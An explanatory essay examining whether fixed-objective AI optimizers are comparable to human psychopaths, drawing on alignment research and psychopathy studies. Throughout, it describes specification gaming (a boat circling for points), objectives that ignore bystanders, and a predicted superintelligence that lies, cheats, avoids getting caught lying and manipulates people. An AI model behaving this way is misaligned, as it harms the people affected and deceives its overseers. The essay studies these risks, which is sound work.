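# Does Psychopathy Research Support Comparing Fixed-Objective AI to Human Psychopaths?

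## What is being compared

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI systems that pursue a goal set by their designers, regardless of the harm they cause, to human psychopaths, by which they mean people who use others without guilt or pity. The comparison is partly a warning and partly a research proposal. Psychologists have studied psychopathic people for decades, mostly in prisons. If those people resemble badly designed AI systems, engineers could use the findings to predict how such systems will behave and to make them safer. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on which systems and which people it refers to, and writers often leave both vague.

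### The fixed-objective optimizer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the AI side of the comparison in *If We Succeed* (2022). He argues that AI researchers have worked since the field began within a "standard model" in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The idea of rationality behind this model is much older than computers. Aristotle thought that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty by proposing that people weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent with suitably consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

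In symbols, let U be the objective function, the rule that turns each outcome into a score, and let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to outcome s. The machine picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

which is the action with the highest score on average. An even chance of 10 points or nothing averages 5, so it loses to a certain 6. A fixed-objective optimizer is a system that chooses in this way, with a U that somebody gave it, and never revises U.

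Suppose a machine has ten units of effort to divide between output, x, and care for bystanders, y, so that x + y = 10. Its designers told it to maximize U = x, which leaves out bystanders. An even split scores 5 and putting everything into output scores 10, so the machine puts all ten units into output. The designers may well have wanted something else. If they really valued √x + √y, with diminishing returns on both, the even split was worth about 4.5 to them and the machine's choice is worth only about 3.2, even though it maximizes U.

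The harm to bystanders comes from an omission in U, not from malice. A malicious machine would have a U that rises when bystanders suffer, and it would spend effort on making them suffer. This machine would spend none, because each unit spent that way would reduce output by a point. If looking after bystanders happened to raise output (perhaps because they are also customers), the machine would do it, but only for as long as it raised output. Including bystanders in U is not enough to fix this if their weight is too small. With U = x + 0.1y, moving one unit from output to care subtracts 1 from U and adds only 0.1, so the machine still puts all ten units into output.

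Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, stated the general problem. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this. In their model, a robot's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute that is in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

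Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster, since a floor might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, if the achievable states above any given level of human utility form a closed and bounded set, then for any chosen level, a low enough floor on a missing attribute guarantees that the robot leaves human utility below that level. They illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and community well-being. Total utility to the designers rises for a while, levels off and then falls, so someone checking early would have found the system doing well.

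Much of this argument depends on the objective being fixed. In the same model, a person who can update the robot's objective at intervals does get value from the robot. Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. He cites a result showing that, under its model's assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off. Such machines fall outside the comparison, or at least outside the version relevant here.

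Real systems can show the same gap between what people score and what they want. This is one form of what AI researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation but that developers or users did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a famous case in which researchers used the in-game score of a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, to train a program that they expected to finish the race. Instead, it circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it outscored human players by about 20 percent.

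The boat learned which actions to take from numerical rewards and penalties, a method called reinforcement learning. The finished program may have only a set of habits that happened to score well in training, rather than a U that it maximizes. It is even less certain that a large language model maximizes a U. Developers first train such a system to predict human text, then train it further to act as an assistant or agent. They use numerical objectives at both stages, but this does not establish whether the resulting model is a fixed-objective optimizer.

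### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a disputed personality construct that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, trace the modern concept to Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described people who seemed charming and normal but had shallow emotions and no remorse or shame. Cleckley did not think crime defined psychopaths, and some of those he described never broke the law. Robert Hare built on Cleckley's work, but his test, which he developed on prisoners, gives criminality more weight.

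Most researchers treat that test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), as the standard. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it clearly applies. Totals run from 0 to 40. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, sorts 18 of the items into two factors, each with two facets. The other two count only towards the total.

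| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal-affective traits | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulation |
| Interpersonal-affective traits | Affective | lack of remorse; shallow emotion; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Impulsive-antisocial traits | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals |
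| Impulsive-antisocial traits | Antisocial | poor behavioural control; early conduct problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |
| Neither | None | promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short-term marital relationships |

Under the scoring in this table, someone with full marks on all eight interpersonal-affective items and both unassigned items, but zero on the impulsive-antisocial ones, would score 20. Researchers usually set the threshold for psychopathy at 25 or 30, so the cold, patient, calculating figure people tend to picture when they call a machine a psychopath would not qualify as one on the PCL-R. One item, lack of realistic long-term goals, describes nearly the opposite of an optimizer. Scores on the two factors are correlated, but not strongly. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues,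 2025) reports a correlation of 0.27 among 39 high-scoring men and cites values between 0.39 and 0.54 from larger samples.

The threshold is a convention. North American researchers generally use 30 and Europeans 25, so an inmate who scores 27 would generally be classed as a psychopath in Europe but not in North America. In the Spanish prison sample in *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality*, 80 inmates (39 percent) met the European threshold and 28 (14 percent) met the American one. Pieperhoff and colleagues used an even lower threshold of 20, because the average in an earlier German forensic sample was only about 19. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, the evidence mostly favours treating psychopathy as a matter of degree, in which case no threshold marks a real boundary between kinds of people.

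In 2009 Christopher Patrick and colleagues proposed a different division of the traits, the triarchic model, which has three components. Boldness covers fearlessness, tolerance of stress and social assertiveness. Meanness covers callous exploitation of other people, up to cruelty. Disinhibition covers poor impulse control and difficulty waiting for a reward. The ten-unit machine would look mean to the bystanders, and perhaps bold, since it has no fear to overcome. It would not look disinhibited, because an optimizer gives up a larger later score for a smaller immediate one only if its objective function discounts the future steeply enough.

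Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend on all these choices. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples, covering 11,497 adults, and put the rate in the general population at 4.5 percent. Studies using the PCL-R or a version of it gave 1.2 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero, while studies using other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4 percent. Part of that gap may come from differences in who took each test, because the difference between instruments narrowly missed statistical significance once the analysis allowed for the type of sample. The rate was 12.9 percent among employees of companies and other organizations, against 1.9 percent in community samples, but the employee figure rests on three studies and 668 people. Among North American prisoners, at a threshold of 30, the rates were 15.7 percent for men and 10.3 percent for women.

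Pieperhoff and colleagues note that neither the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, nor the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, lists psychopathy as a separate personality disorder. The closest DSM entry is antisocial personality disorder. According to *Monitoring the emotional facial reactions of individuals with antisocial personality disorder*, every psychopathic person has this disorder, but many people with the disorder are not psychopathic, and cold-heartedness is one of the main differences. Cleckley's law-abiding psychopaths do not fit this description well, and some researchers doubt that psychopathy is a coherent construct at all. Journalists and AI writers mostly use "sociopath" as a loose synonym for "psychopath", and neither manual has an entry for it.

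### How the comparison spread

The press compared AI to psychopaths before most scholars did. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, collects headlines including a 2018 story about "Norman", billed as the world's first psychopath AI; "What can psychopaths teach us about AI?" from 2019; "All AIs are psychopaths" from 2020; and "Artificial Psychopathy" from 2023. Norman is a poor precedent for the argument about optimizers, because it wasn't pursuing a goal at anyone's expense. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had trained an image-captioning program on captions from a web forum about gruesome deaths, and it described inkblots as killings. It shared only its subject matter with the popular image of the psychopath. That image comes mostly from films and true-crime documentaries, which, according to *Is it good to be bad?*, have taught the public to expect madmen,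 serial killers and unscrupulous geniuses.

The scholarly and forum versions of the comparison focus on the psychopath's indifference and leave out the gore. Nerantzi, a legal scholar, draws an analogy between two kinds of amoral but rational agent and explicitly links it to the goal-achieving design that Russell describes. A 2022 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, used laboratory studies of psychopathy as a source of advice on building advanced AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued for a version of the comparison that concerns future systems.

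### Three ways the comparison could hold

"This AI is like a psychopath" may be a claim about behaviour, mechanism or prediction, so people who accept the comparison and people who reject it can easily be arguing about different claims.

As a claim about behaviour, the comparison is fairly modest. On this reading, an optimizer and a psychopathic person both harm or mislead others when doing so is useful, then carry on as if nothing had happened. A record of what each does is enough to check this. But even a real overlap in behaviour may explain very little. Suppose two drivers run the same red light, one because he did not see it and the other because he saw it but was late for work. A brighter lamp would help with the first driver and a fine with the second, but footage of the junction would not show which remedy each one needed.

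The claim about mechanism is that similar behaviour has a similar cause. Bystanders' welfare does not appear in the ten-unit machine's U, so information about bystanders changes its choice only when it bears on output. A psychopathic person who shared that mechanism would register somebody else's distress accurately but give it no weight of its own. If they never register the distress, or act before it can affect the decision, the victim is no better off but the mechanism is different. "Gives too little weight to others" is too broad a description of the cause because it fits almost any selfish act, and a description in terms of neurons is too narrow because it fits no computer program. The description has to be specific enough that an experiment on people could count against it, but general enough that a machine could satisfy it.

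Prediction is the hardest test of the comparison, and the one that matters to anyone who wants to apply psychopathy research to machines. To pass it, a finding about psychopathic people must reliably support conclusions about an AI system, or the other way round. Suppose that psychopathic volunteers in an experiment keep choosing an option after it has started to cost them money. If the comparison supports predictions, an engineer should expect the AI system to persist in a similar way, and should be right more often than a colleague who looked only at the system's objective and training. Knowing that psychopathic people are callous does not help predict the ten-unit machine's indifference, because that indifference follows from U = x by arithmetic.

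A shared mechanism would make such predictions more believable but wouldn't guarantee them, because the person and the machine would still be very different in other ways. Boredom, anger or a wish to impress the interviewer can affect how a person who gives no weight to other people's pain behaves in an experiment, while the machine with ten units of effort is guided only by x.

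## The case that the comparison holds

Nerantzi, the 2022 LessWrong essay and Byrnes all defend some version of the comparison, but they rely on different ideas of the psychopath and use the comparison for different purposes. Nerantzi is interested in who deserves blame for a crime. The essay offers rules for engineers, and Byrnes is trying to predict how superhuman AI will behave.

### Amoral but rational

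Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote in 1981 that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination." Nerantzi begins with Abbott because he sounds a little like an AI system that can discuss grief without feeling any. She argues that empathy and moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion are crucial to moral judgment and motivation. Psychopaths and AI agents lack these, she says, but can still work out the best means to their ends. She concludes that both are "amoral calculators" that will do harm when it is the best way to reach a goal, because they have no moral emotions to restrain them.

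The AI in Nerantzi's comparison is the textbook "rational agent", the design that Russell calls the standard model. Such an agent might blackmail its opponent to win a game of chess, or manipulate a market to maximize profits. It may also be good at reading people. Some software infers emotions from faces, voices or heart rhythms, so a customer-service chatbot can detect that a caller is angry and reply soothingly. Nerantzi treats this as cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) without affective empathy (being moved by it), and she reads the psychopathy literature as showing the same split. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) produced the split deliberately by amplifying psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian traits in a language model.

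Nerantzi limits her claim to "subclinical" psychopaths, whom other writers call primary, corporate or successful. Their interpersonal-affective traits are as pronounced as those of clinical psychopaths, but their impulsive-antisocial traits are only mildly raised. They manipulate people and feel no remorse, yet they plan ahead and often do well in white-collar jobs, especially in finance. Her argument needs this restriction because impulsive people without realistic plans are a poor match for an optimizer. But the restriction also makes much of the evidence harder to apply. Researchers have mostly studied prisoners, while many of the people she means would fall below the PCL-R threshold. Findings about prisoners who score high on both sets of traits may not apply to a calm and successful manipulator.

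Nerantzi does not think that emotions in general get in the way of reason. She retells the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's account of Elliot, a businessman who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery, and then struggled even to choose a doctor's appointment. If choosing well depends on emotion, a person with no emotions should be bad at working out how to reach a goal. Nerantzi avoids this problem by claiming only that psychopaths lack the moral emotions. People seem to need some emotions to be instrumentally rational, but an AI agent, which presumably has none, can choose an appointment using only an objective function and a way to search.

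Her case for the shared rationality relies partly on *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational, self-interested agent of neoclassical economics. Several scholars have argued over the past decade that *homo economicus* looks like a subclinical psychopath because he is emotionally shallow, manipulative and opportunistic. AI researchers have compared their own agents to him too. But psychopaths and AI agents could each resemble *homo economicus* without closely resembling each other, and calling both "self-interested" obscures a difference. A psychopathic executive wants money or status for himself, whereas the machine with ten units of effort puts them all into output because its designers set U = x. Nerantzi herself also notes that an AI agent selects actions to achieve goals it may be unable to choose or reassess, so it lacks autonomy in the sense philosophers apply to people.

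Nerantzi also concedes that psychopathic people and AI agents lack moral emotions for different reasons. A psychopathic person is conscious and could in principle feel guilt. There is no good evidence that an AI agent is sentient, so it probably could not. Nerantzi tries to narrow this gap with a 2016 study that linked psychopathy to a high tolerance for pain, and that tolerance to indifference to other people's pain. This doesn't help much, because a person who feels less pain than most is still very different from a machine that feels nothing. She argues that both still lack moral emotions, whatever the cause.

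Nerantzi's argument supports only a likeness in behaviour, which may be enough for her purposes. Legal scholars disagree about whether psychopaths deserve punishment if they cannot feel the force of moral reasons. Some would excuse them. Others hold them responsible because they can reason about what they do, but then have to explain why an AI agent that reasons equally well should not be responsible too. Anyone who excuses AI agents because they lack moral emotions seems to have a reason to excuse psychopaths as well. The comparison can expose such inconsistencies without predicting anything about either group. It is less useful to engineers because it leaves the mechanism open.

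### Two missing capacities

The LessWrong essay has a more ambitious aim, which is to identify the computations behind psychopathy and keep them out of future AI agents. The comparison therefore has to hold for mechanism and prediction as well as behaviour.

The essay proposes one main cause for each of the PCL-R's two factors. For the interpersonal-affective traits, the cause is that perspective-taking is optional. Most people automatically track what others see, believe and feel, even when it slows them down. In one experiment, psychopathic prisoners could take another's viewpoint when told to but seemed to do so less automatically. The essay infers that psychopathic people consider what someone else is thinking or feeling when it is useful, such as for manipulation, and can ignore it otherwise. This makes it easier to hurt people, because their suffering need not come to mind.

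The proposed cause of impulsive-antisocial traits is weak learning from punishment, particularly weak passive avoidance (learning to withhold an action because it was punished). The essay relies on an experiment in which psychopathic participants learned from gains about as well as other people did but kept making choices that lost them points. To explain how this weakness could lead to a criminal career, the essay turns to how people learn to behave. Toddlers are often aggressive, and most of them stop partly because other children reject them. Societies also enforce their rules mainly by punishing people who break them, not by rewarding people who follow them. A person on whom punishment had little effect might therefore never properly learn the rules.

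The essay only briefly discusses goal fixation, the tendency to overlook information unrelated to one's current goal. The author suspects that it is a by-product of weak learning from punishment, since somebody who chases a reward without considering the possible penalties will look fixated on the reward. The author offers this only as an intuition, and the causation could easily run the other way, because people who don't notice a penalty when their attention is elsewhere cannot learn from it.

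Put as an argument, the essay's reasoning is that psychopathy comes largely from these two missing capacities, that an AI agent which pursues rewards among other agents could lack the same two, and that engineers who want to avoid psychopathic AI should therefore build both in. The essay turns the conclusion into design rules:

- Train models that reliably predict what people value, both in general and in the case of the particular people an action would affect.
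- Feed those predictions into the agent's choice of action.
- Make sure that the agent cannot skip this step.
- Make sure that the agent learns from punishment as robustly as it learns from reward.

The natural starting point for the predictions would be something like inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers goals from observed behaviour. The essay's author acknowledges that the rule about punishment is harder to apply, because most current reinforcement learning combines rewards and penalties in one number. He or she expects learning from rewards and learning from penalties to separate as AI agents take on many goals over long periods, much as they seem to have separated in animal brains.

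The ten-unit example shows which of these rules would change the machine's behavior. Suppose the machine has to predict how each action will affect the bystanders before it chooses. Perspective-taking is now automatic, but the machine still puts all ten units into output because U = x gives the prediction no weight. Giving bystanders a small weight in U changes nothing either, and once their weight exceeds that of output, the machine spends everything on them and produces nothing. To get a sensible balance, the designers need to know how people trade output against bystanders' welfare, including how quickly the benefit of each falls off. The essay calls for a method of combining the predictions with the agent's own values but does not provide one, and studies of psychopathic prisoners are unlikely to do so. Most people have some concern for others as well as automatic perspective-taking,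 so the fact that they behave better than psychopaths does not show what perspective-taking alone would achieve in a machine.

The essay also describes different psychopaths from Nerantzi's. Its advice about punishment comes from the impulsive-antisocial traits, which she largely sets aside because they make a person worse at calculating, so an engineer could accept both arguments only if they apply to different people.

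### Ruthless by default

Byrnes, who objected to the essay's talk of deficits in a comment on it, locates the danger in what goal-directed systems do when they are working well. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, with no concern for whether anyone lives or dies. "By default" here means unless somebody invents techniques that do not yet exist. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

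1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, would be choosing actions that it could almost never hit on at random. Something has to explain how it finds them.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that lead to the outcomes it is after, or it imitates people who already know what to do.
3. Search picks whatever raises the objective, by any available means. The result is ruthless unless programmers add something to prevent it, and nobody yet knows what to add.
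4. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out.
5. ASI will therefore depend on search, and will be ruthless by default.

Byrnes calls the search route "consequentialism", meaning a way of choosing actions rather than the ethical theory. It includes reinforcement learning as well as planning, in which a system uses a model of the world to compare possible courses of action. He thinks these methods turn harmless-sounding objectives into dangerous ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". As evidence, he cites the experience of people who built such systems before language models took over the field and saw plenty of behaviour like that of the boat that circled for points. He does not object to ruthless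 programs for playing chess or designing chips.

Human beings look like a counterexample because most people aren't ruthless, even though Byrnes believes that their brains also choose actions through reinforcement learning and planning. He explains this by proposing that evolution gave people social instincts, which make them care about others for their own sake. On this view, a psychopathic person would learn and plan in the ordinary way but have unusually weak social instincts. Of the three arguments, this one offers the best candidate for a mechanism that psychopathic people and AI could share. It could apply to a machine, and experiments on people could count against it, for example by showing that psychopathic people do care about others but fail to notice them in time.

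The five steps do not depend on it, though. None of them mentions psychopathy, and "sociopath" in the title describes the conclusion. Byrnes does use human cases to answer readers who wonder whether an AI might need something like kindness to be competent. He replies that some human sociopaths are intelligent and competent, so social instincts can't be necessary for ability. The weakest step is probably the claim that there are only two explanations. When a reader asked how he knew this, Byrnes said that if there were another plausible route to ASI, he would expect many people to be working on it and would expect to have heard of it. This is some evidence for the claim, but it does not prove it.

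### Why imitators are exempt

An imitator predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. Most of the people it copies are not ruthless, so Byrnes sees no reason for it to be ruthless by default. He places today's large language models mostly in this group because he credits nearly all their abilities to the first stage of their training, in which they learn to predict human text. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, independently argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and rebut six opposing arguments.

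The exemption covers only ruthlessness, so other bad behaviour is still possible. Byrnes considers Sydney, Bing's 2023 chatbot, badly misaligned, but he says that its developers used no reinforcement learning and that it went wrong in a very human way.

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, especially on tasks such as coding where a program can check the answer. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that language models still get most of their ability from imitation. Even if half of training compute went to reinforcement learning of this kind, it might supply only about 0.01 percent of the information that the model takes in. In an invented example, imitation raises a model's chance of completing a task from 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent. The first increase is about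 322 doublings, while the second is about 900-fold, or roughly ten doublings.

Doublings may not be the right thing to count. Byrnes himself says that a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. One reader added that a model's goals and dispositions might take up very little information and still determine whether it is dangerous. Byrnes broadly agreed, but pointed out that models also pick up goal-like habits from human text. He thinks that imitation gives language models some "niceness" and that reinforcement learning dilutes it at an unknown rate.

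### What new mathematics does to the argument

Because Byrnes thinks imitation has a ceiling, he sees two possible routes to ASI. In the first, language models keep getting their powers mainly from imitation and never get far beyond human data, so ASI comes from a new kind of AI that relies on search. In the second, somebody finds a way for language models to reach ASI, but only by giving them the full power of search, which makes them ruthless by default. Byrnes expects the first, but he thinks it hardly matters which happens because both lead to ruthless AI.

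His test for going "far beyond human data" is whether millions of language models, sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would develop new sciences and technologies, as humanity did with no outside help. He thinks current language models can't do this. In his view, they can imitate someone who knows a subject, or who has studied it for a month, but not the process by which a person comes to understand a subject that is new to everyone. His post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* defends the same point.

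Language models have produced several new mathematical results since Byrnes set out this fork in February 2026. Physics World reported that OpenAI had used AI to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. It also described a language model's proof, less than a page long, for another Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in using probability theory, but the model took a different approach. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed, appeared in July. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the counterexample fits into a single social media post and shows that the conjecture is false in every dimension above two. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) noted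 that OpenAI published ten more results from its latest model in August.

In response to the unit distance and Jacobian results, Byrnes argued that mathematicians could understand the new proofs fairly quickly because they already had the necessary concepts or could find them in human textbooks. He contrasted this with the 200 years in which people built modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, a program that overtook centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within 72 hours of training. The new results do fall well short of the sealed box. But a model has gone some distance beyond its human data if it solves a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, using a method they had not tried. This makes it harder to believe Byrnes's claim that language models will *never* get far beyond that data.

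This gives more weight to the other possibility, that language models gain such power by drawing on search and become ruthless. Mathematics is also a likely place for that to begin. Computers can check proofs, so developers can use reinforcement learning to reward correct ones. Byrnes himself thinks language models do best where they have both human examples and automatic checks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to the recent results. Byrnes understood that nobody had released the model's reasoning for the Jacobian counterexample.

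The language-model branch is easier to test than the one Byrnes prefers, which concerns a kind of AI that does not exist yet. If he is right, language models should become more ruthless as reinforcement learning accounts for more of their ability. His claim that only ruthless search can take them further will look wrong if they keep getting more capable and remain considerate. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that this might happen if a model that starts out imitating people learns to pursue long-term goals and keeps human-like ones. Byrnes doubts that it would last. A system that goes on learning without human help needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this selection would have to serve an objective, and that the objective would gradually displace what the system had learned from people.

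### The facts the arguments need

The three arguments rely on the following factual claims, each of which evidence could undermine.

| Factual claim | Who needs it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people have strong interpersonal-affective traits and still plan well in pursuit of their own interests | Nerantzi | Such people reliably making choices that defeat their own goals |
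| These people lack moral emotions and empathy | Nerantzi | Normal reactions to others' distress under some conditions |
| Optional perspective-taking explains much of psychopathic callousness | The LessWrong essay | Callous people who take others' perspectives automatically |
| Psychopathic people learn poorly from punishment, and their goal fixation follows from this | The LessWrong essay | Normal learning once they attend to the penalty, or fixation where there is no penalty |
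| An AI agent that lacked the same capacities would go wrong in similar ways, and supplying them would help | The LessWrong essay | An agent with both capacities that still exploits people |
| Reinforcement learning and planning produce ruthlessness unless something like social instincts prevents it | Byrnes | Capable agents built this way that stay considerate without any such addition |
| Language models can get far beyond human data only by becoming ruthless | Byrnes | Models that keep making discoveries on their own with no increase in ruthlessness |

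## The case that the comparison misleads

The comparison could mislead people even if every claim in that table is true. Calling a machine a psychopath suggests that something in it has gone wrong and that it wants the sorts of things a ruthless person wants. The comparison also assumes that capable AI will pursue one fixed goal at everyone else's expense, which several critics deny.

### Is anything broken?

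In *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013) test whether psychopathy is a mental disorder under Jerome Wakefield's influential definition of disorder as "harmful dysfunction". The condition must cause harm, and it must arise because some psychological mechanism fails to do what natural selection designed it to do. Dementia meets both conditions because the person's memory no longer works properly and they suffer as a result. A burglar also causes harm, but his burglaries alone are not evidence that anything in his mind has failed.

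The ten-unit machine is like the burglar. It harms bystanders, but its job is to find the action with the highest U, and it does that perfectly. No part of it is faulty, so the only repair is to change U.

A defender of the comparison can reply that misalignment is a dysfunction in the sense that the machine failed at its real job, which was to give its designers what they wanted. The CoastRunners boat similarly failed to finish its race. But the fault lies in the objective the designers wrote down, and a psychopathic person has no objective that someone else wrote.

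It is also unclear whether psychopathic people are disordered in Wakefield's sense. Krupp and colleagues accept that psychopathic people do disproportionate harm. But any two groups that behave differently, such as English and French speakers, must have somewhat different brains, so brain differences alone do not show that anything has failed. Krupp and colleagues favour the view that psychopathy is an evolved strategy of exploiting other people. Exploiters do well when nearly everyone around them is cooperative and badly when they mostly meet other exploiters, so natural selection could preserve the strategy as long as it stayed rare. *Is it good to be bad?* describes a related idea, that psychopathy is an adaptation to harsh surroundings or stress early in life.

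Handedness offers one way to test whether psychopathy is a mental disorder or an evolved strategy. Problems in early brain development seem to make people more likely to be left-handed or mixed-handed, and people with schizophrenia are left-handed more often than others. If psychopathy is a disorder of this kind, psychopathic people should also be less likely to be right-handed. Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, pooled 16 studies and found no difference in handedness between people high and low in psychopathy, whether in the community, among offenders or among mental health patients. They concluded that the results do not support the disorder model and partly support the evolved-strategy model.

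That conclusion is fair, but the test behind it was fairly weak. The studies covered 1,818 people, according to the website Big Think. It also cites estimates that around 40 percent of people with psychotic disorders are left-handed, compared with 11 percent of the population. Pullman and colleagues would probably have noticed a difference that large. But even in a single comparison of all 1,818 people, split evenly into two groups, chance alone could have produced a gap of nearly three percentage points. The study could easily have missed a small real difference, especially as it compared three populations separately. PsyPost's *Meta-analysis suggests psychopathy may be an adaptation rather than a mental disorder* adds that all the samples included women, although the evolutionary model is about men.

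The test also assumes that a disorder would show up in handedness. *Handedness in Mental and Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Packheiser, Borawski et al., 2025) combined 402 datasets covering more than 202,000 people, according to PsyPost's *Non-right-handedness is more common across multiple mental health conditions*. A link between handedness and several conditions need not hold for all of them. A disorder that impaired only guilt, for example, might not affect which hand a person writes with.

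Pullman and colleagues did find hints that offenders with stronger interpersonal-affective traits were more likely to be right-handed, and those with stronger impulsive-antisocial traits less likely. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of skills such as planning and inhibition, similarly found weaknesses in people with antisocial and disinhibited traits but not in those with interpersonal-affective ones. If there is an impairment, it is more likely to underlie the impulsive and antisocial traits, which Nerantzi largely sets aside.

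Krupp and colleagues rely on different evidence, violence against relatives. In an earlier study, they found that violent offenders with higher PCL-R scores tended to have victims less closely related to them, as expected if psychopathy were a strategy that spares people who share the offender's genes. Among offenders who did not live with relatives, the association was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Critics replied that psychopaths may harm their families in ways the study did not measure, and that psychopathy may be a by-product of other evolved traits. Krupp and colleagues concede the first point but reply to the second that a by-product has no function that could fail, so the critics would still have to find a fault in the mechanisms that produce it. Krupp and a coauthor, Martin Lalumière, also worked on the handedness study, so the two results aren't fully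 independent.

If the evolutionary account is right, this objection to the comparison is much weaker. The psychopath and the optimizer would both be dangerous because they do what selection or design shaped them to do.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to evolution. In his comment on the LessWrong essay, he said that if most people like scary movies and he doesn't, his brain may have an "analog dial" at an unusual setting and need not be broken. Psychopathic volunteers who keep losing points in a laboratory game may find the losses only slightly unpleasant, or may care more about having fun than about winning. In another game, their indifference to losses might help them win. Most people may think about others' feelings out of habit because it usually feels good, and psychopathic people may never form that habit because they don't find it rewarding.

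On this account, a psychopathic person is like an optimizer with unusual weights in U, and so resembles the ten-unit machine more than a person with a missing capacity would. But unusual weights can explain almost any result after the fact, and Byrnes did not claim much confidence in his explanation of perspective-taking. A better test of the general idea would use a penalty that psychopathic volunteers clearly want to avoid. If they still failed to learn from it, a missing ability would be the more likely explanation.

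### Motives a machine need not have

Psychopathic people still have human motives, which the ten-unit machine lacks. They get bored, want status and sometimes enjoy frightening people, and the PCL-R has items for both boredom and grandiosity. If Krupp and colleagues are right, they even tend to spare their relatives.

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, says he sees no reason to expect empathy or sympathy in an arbitrary optimizer. People predict what others will do partly by imagining themselves in the others' place, which he calls empathy. He uses "sympathy" for wincing when somebody else is hurt, and suggests that evolution built it on top of empathy, perhaps starting with care for relatives. A machine that wants only paperclips could model people directly, as it might model any other complicated object, and smile at them if that got it more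 paperclips. Caplan (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's later version of the argument, that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you".

A reader of the 2009 essay asked whether Yudkowsky had just described a human sociopath. Yudkowsky answered that, on his hypothesis, sociopaths have empathy but not sympathy. The paperclip machine needs neither, which could matter for prediction, because a manipulator who understands his victims by consulting his own mind will probably misjudge people whose wants differ greatly from his own. A machine that models people from data need not make the same mistakes, though it may well make others.

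Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to other emotions in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online companion to their 2025 book. Boredom is useful to people because it stops them from repeating an activity when something better may be available, but a machine could get the same benefit by calculating when to try something new. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible variety, then turn the remaining galaxies into the best one and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this tedious, but it would have no reason to give itself a sense of boredom, because boredom would interfere with its goal.

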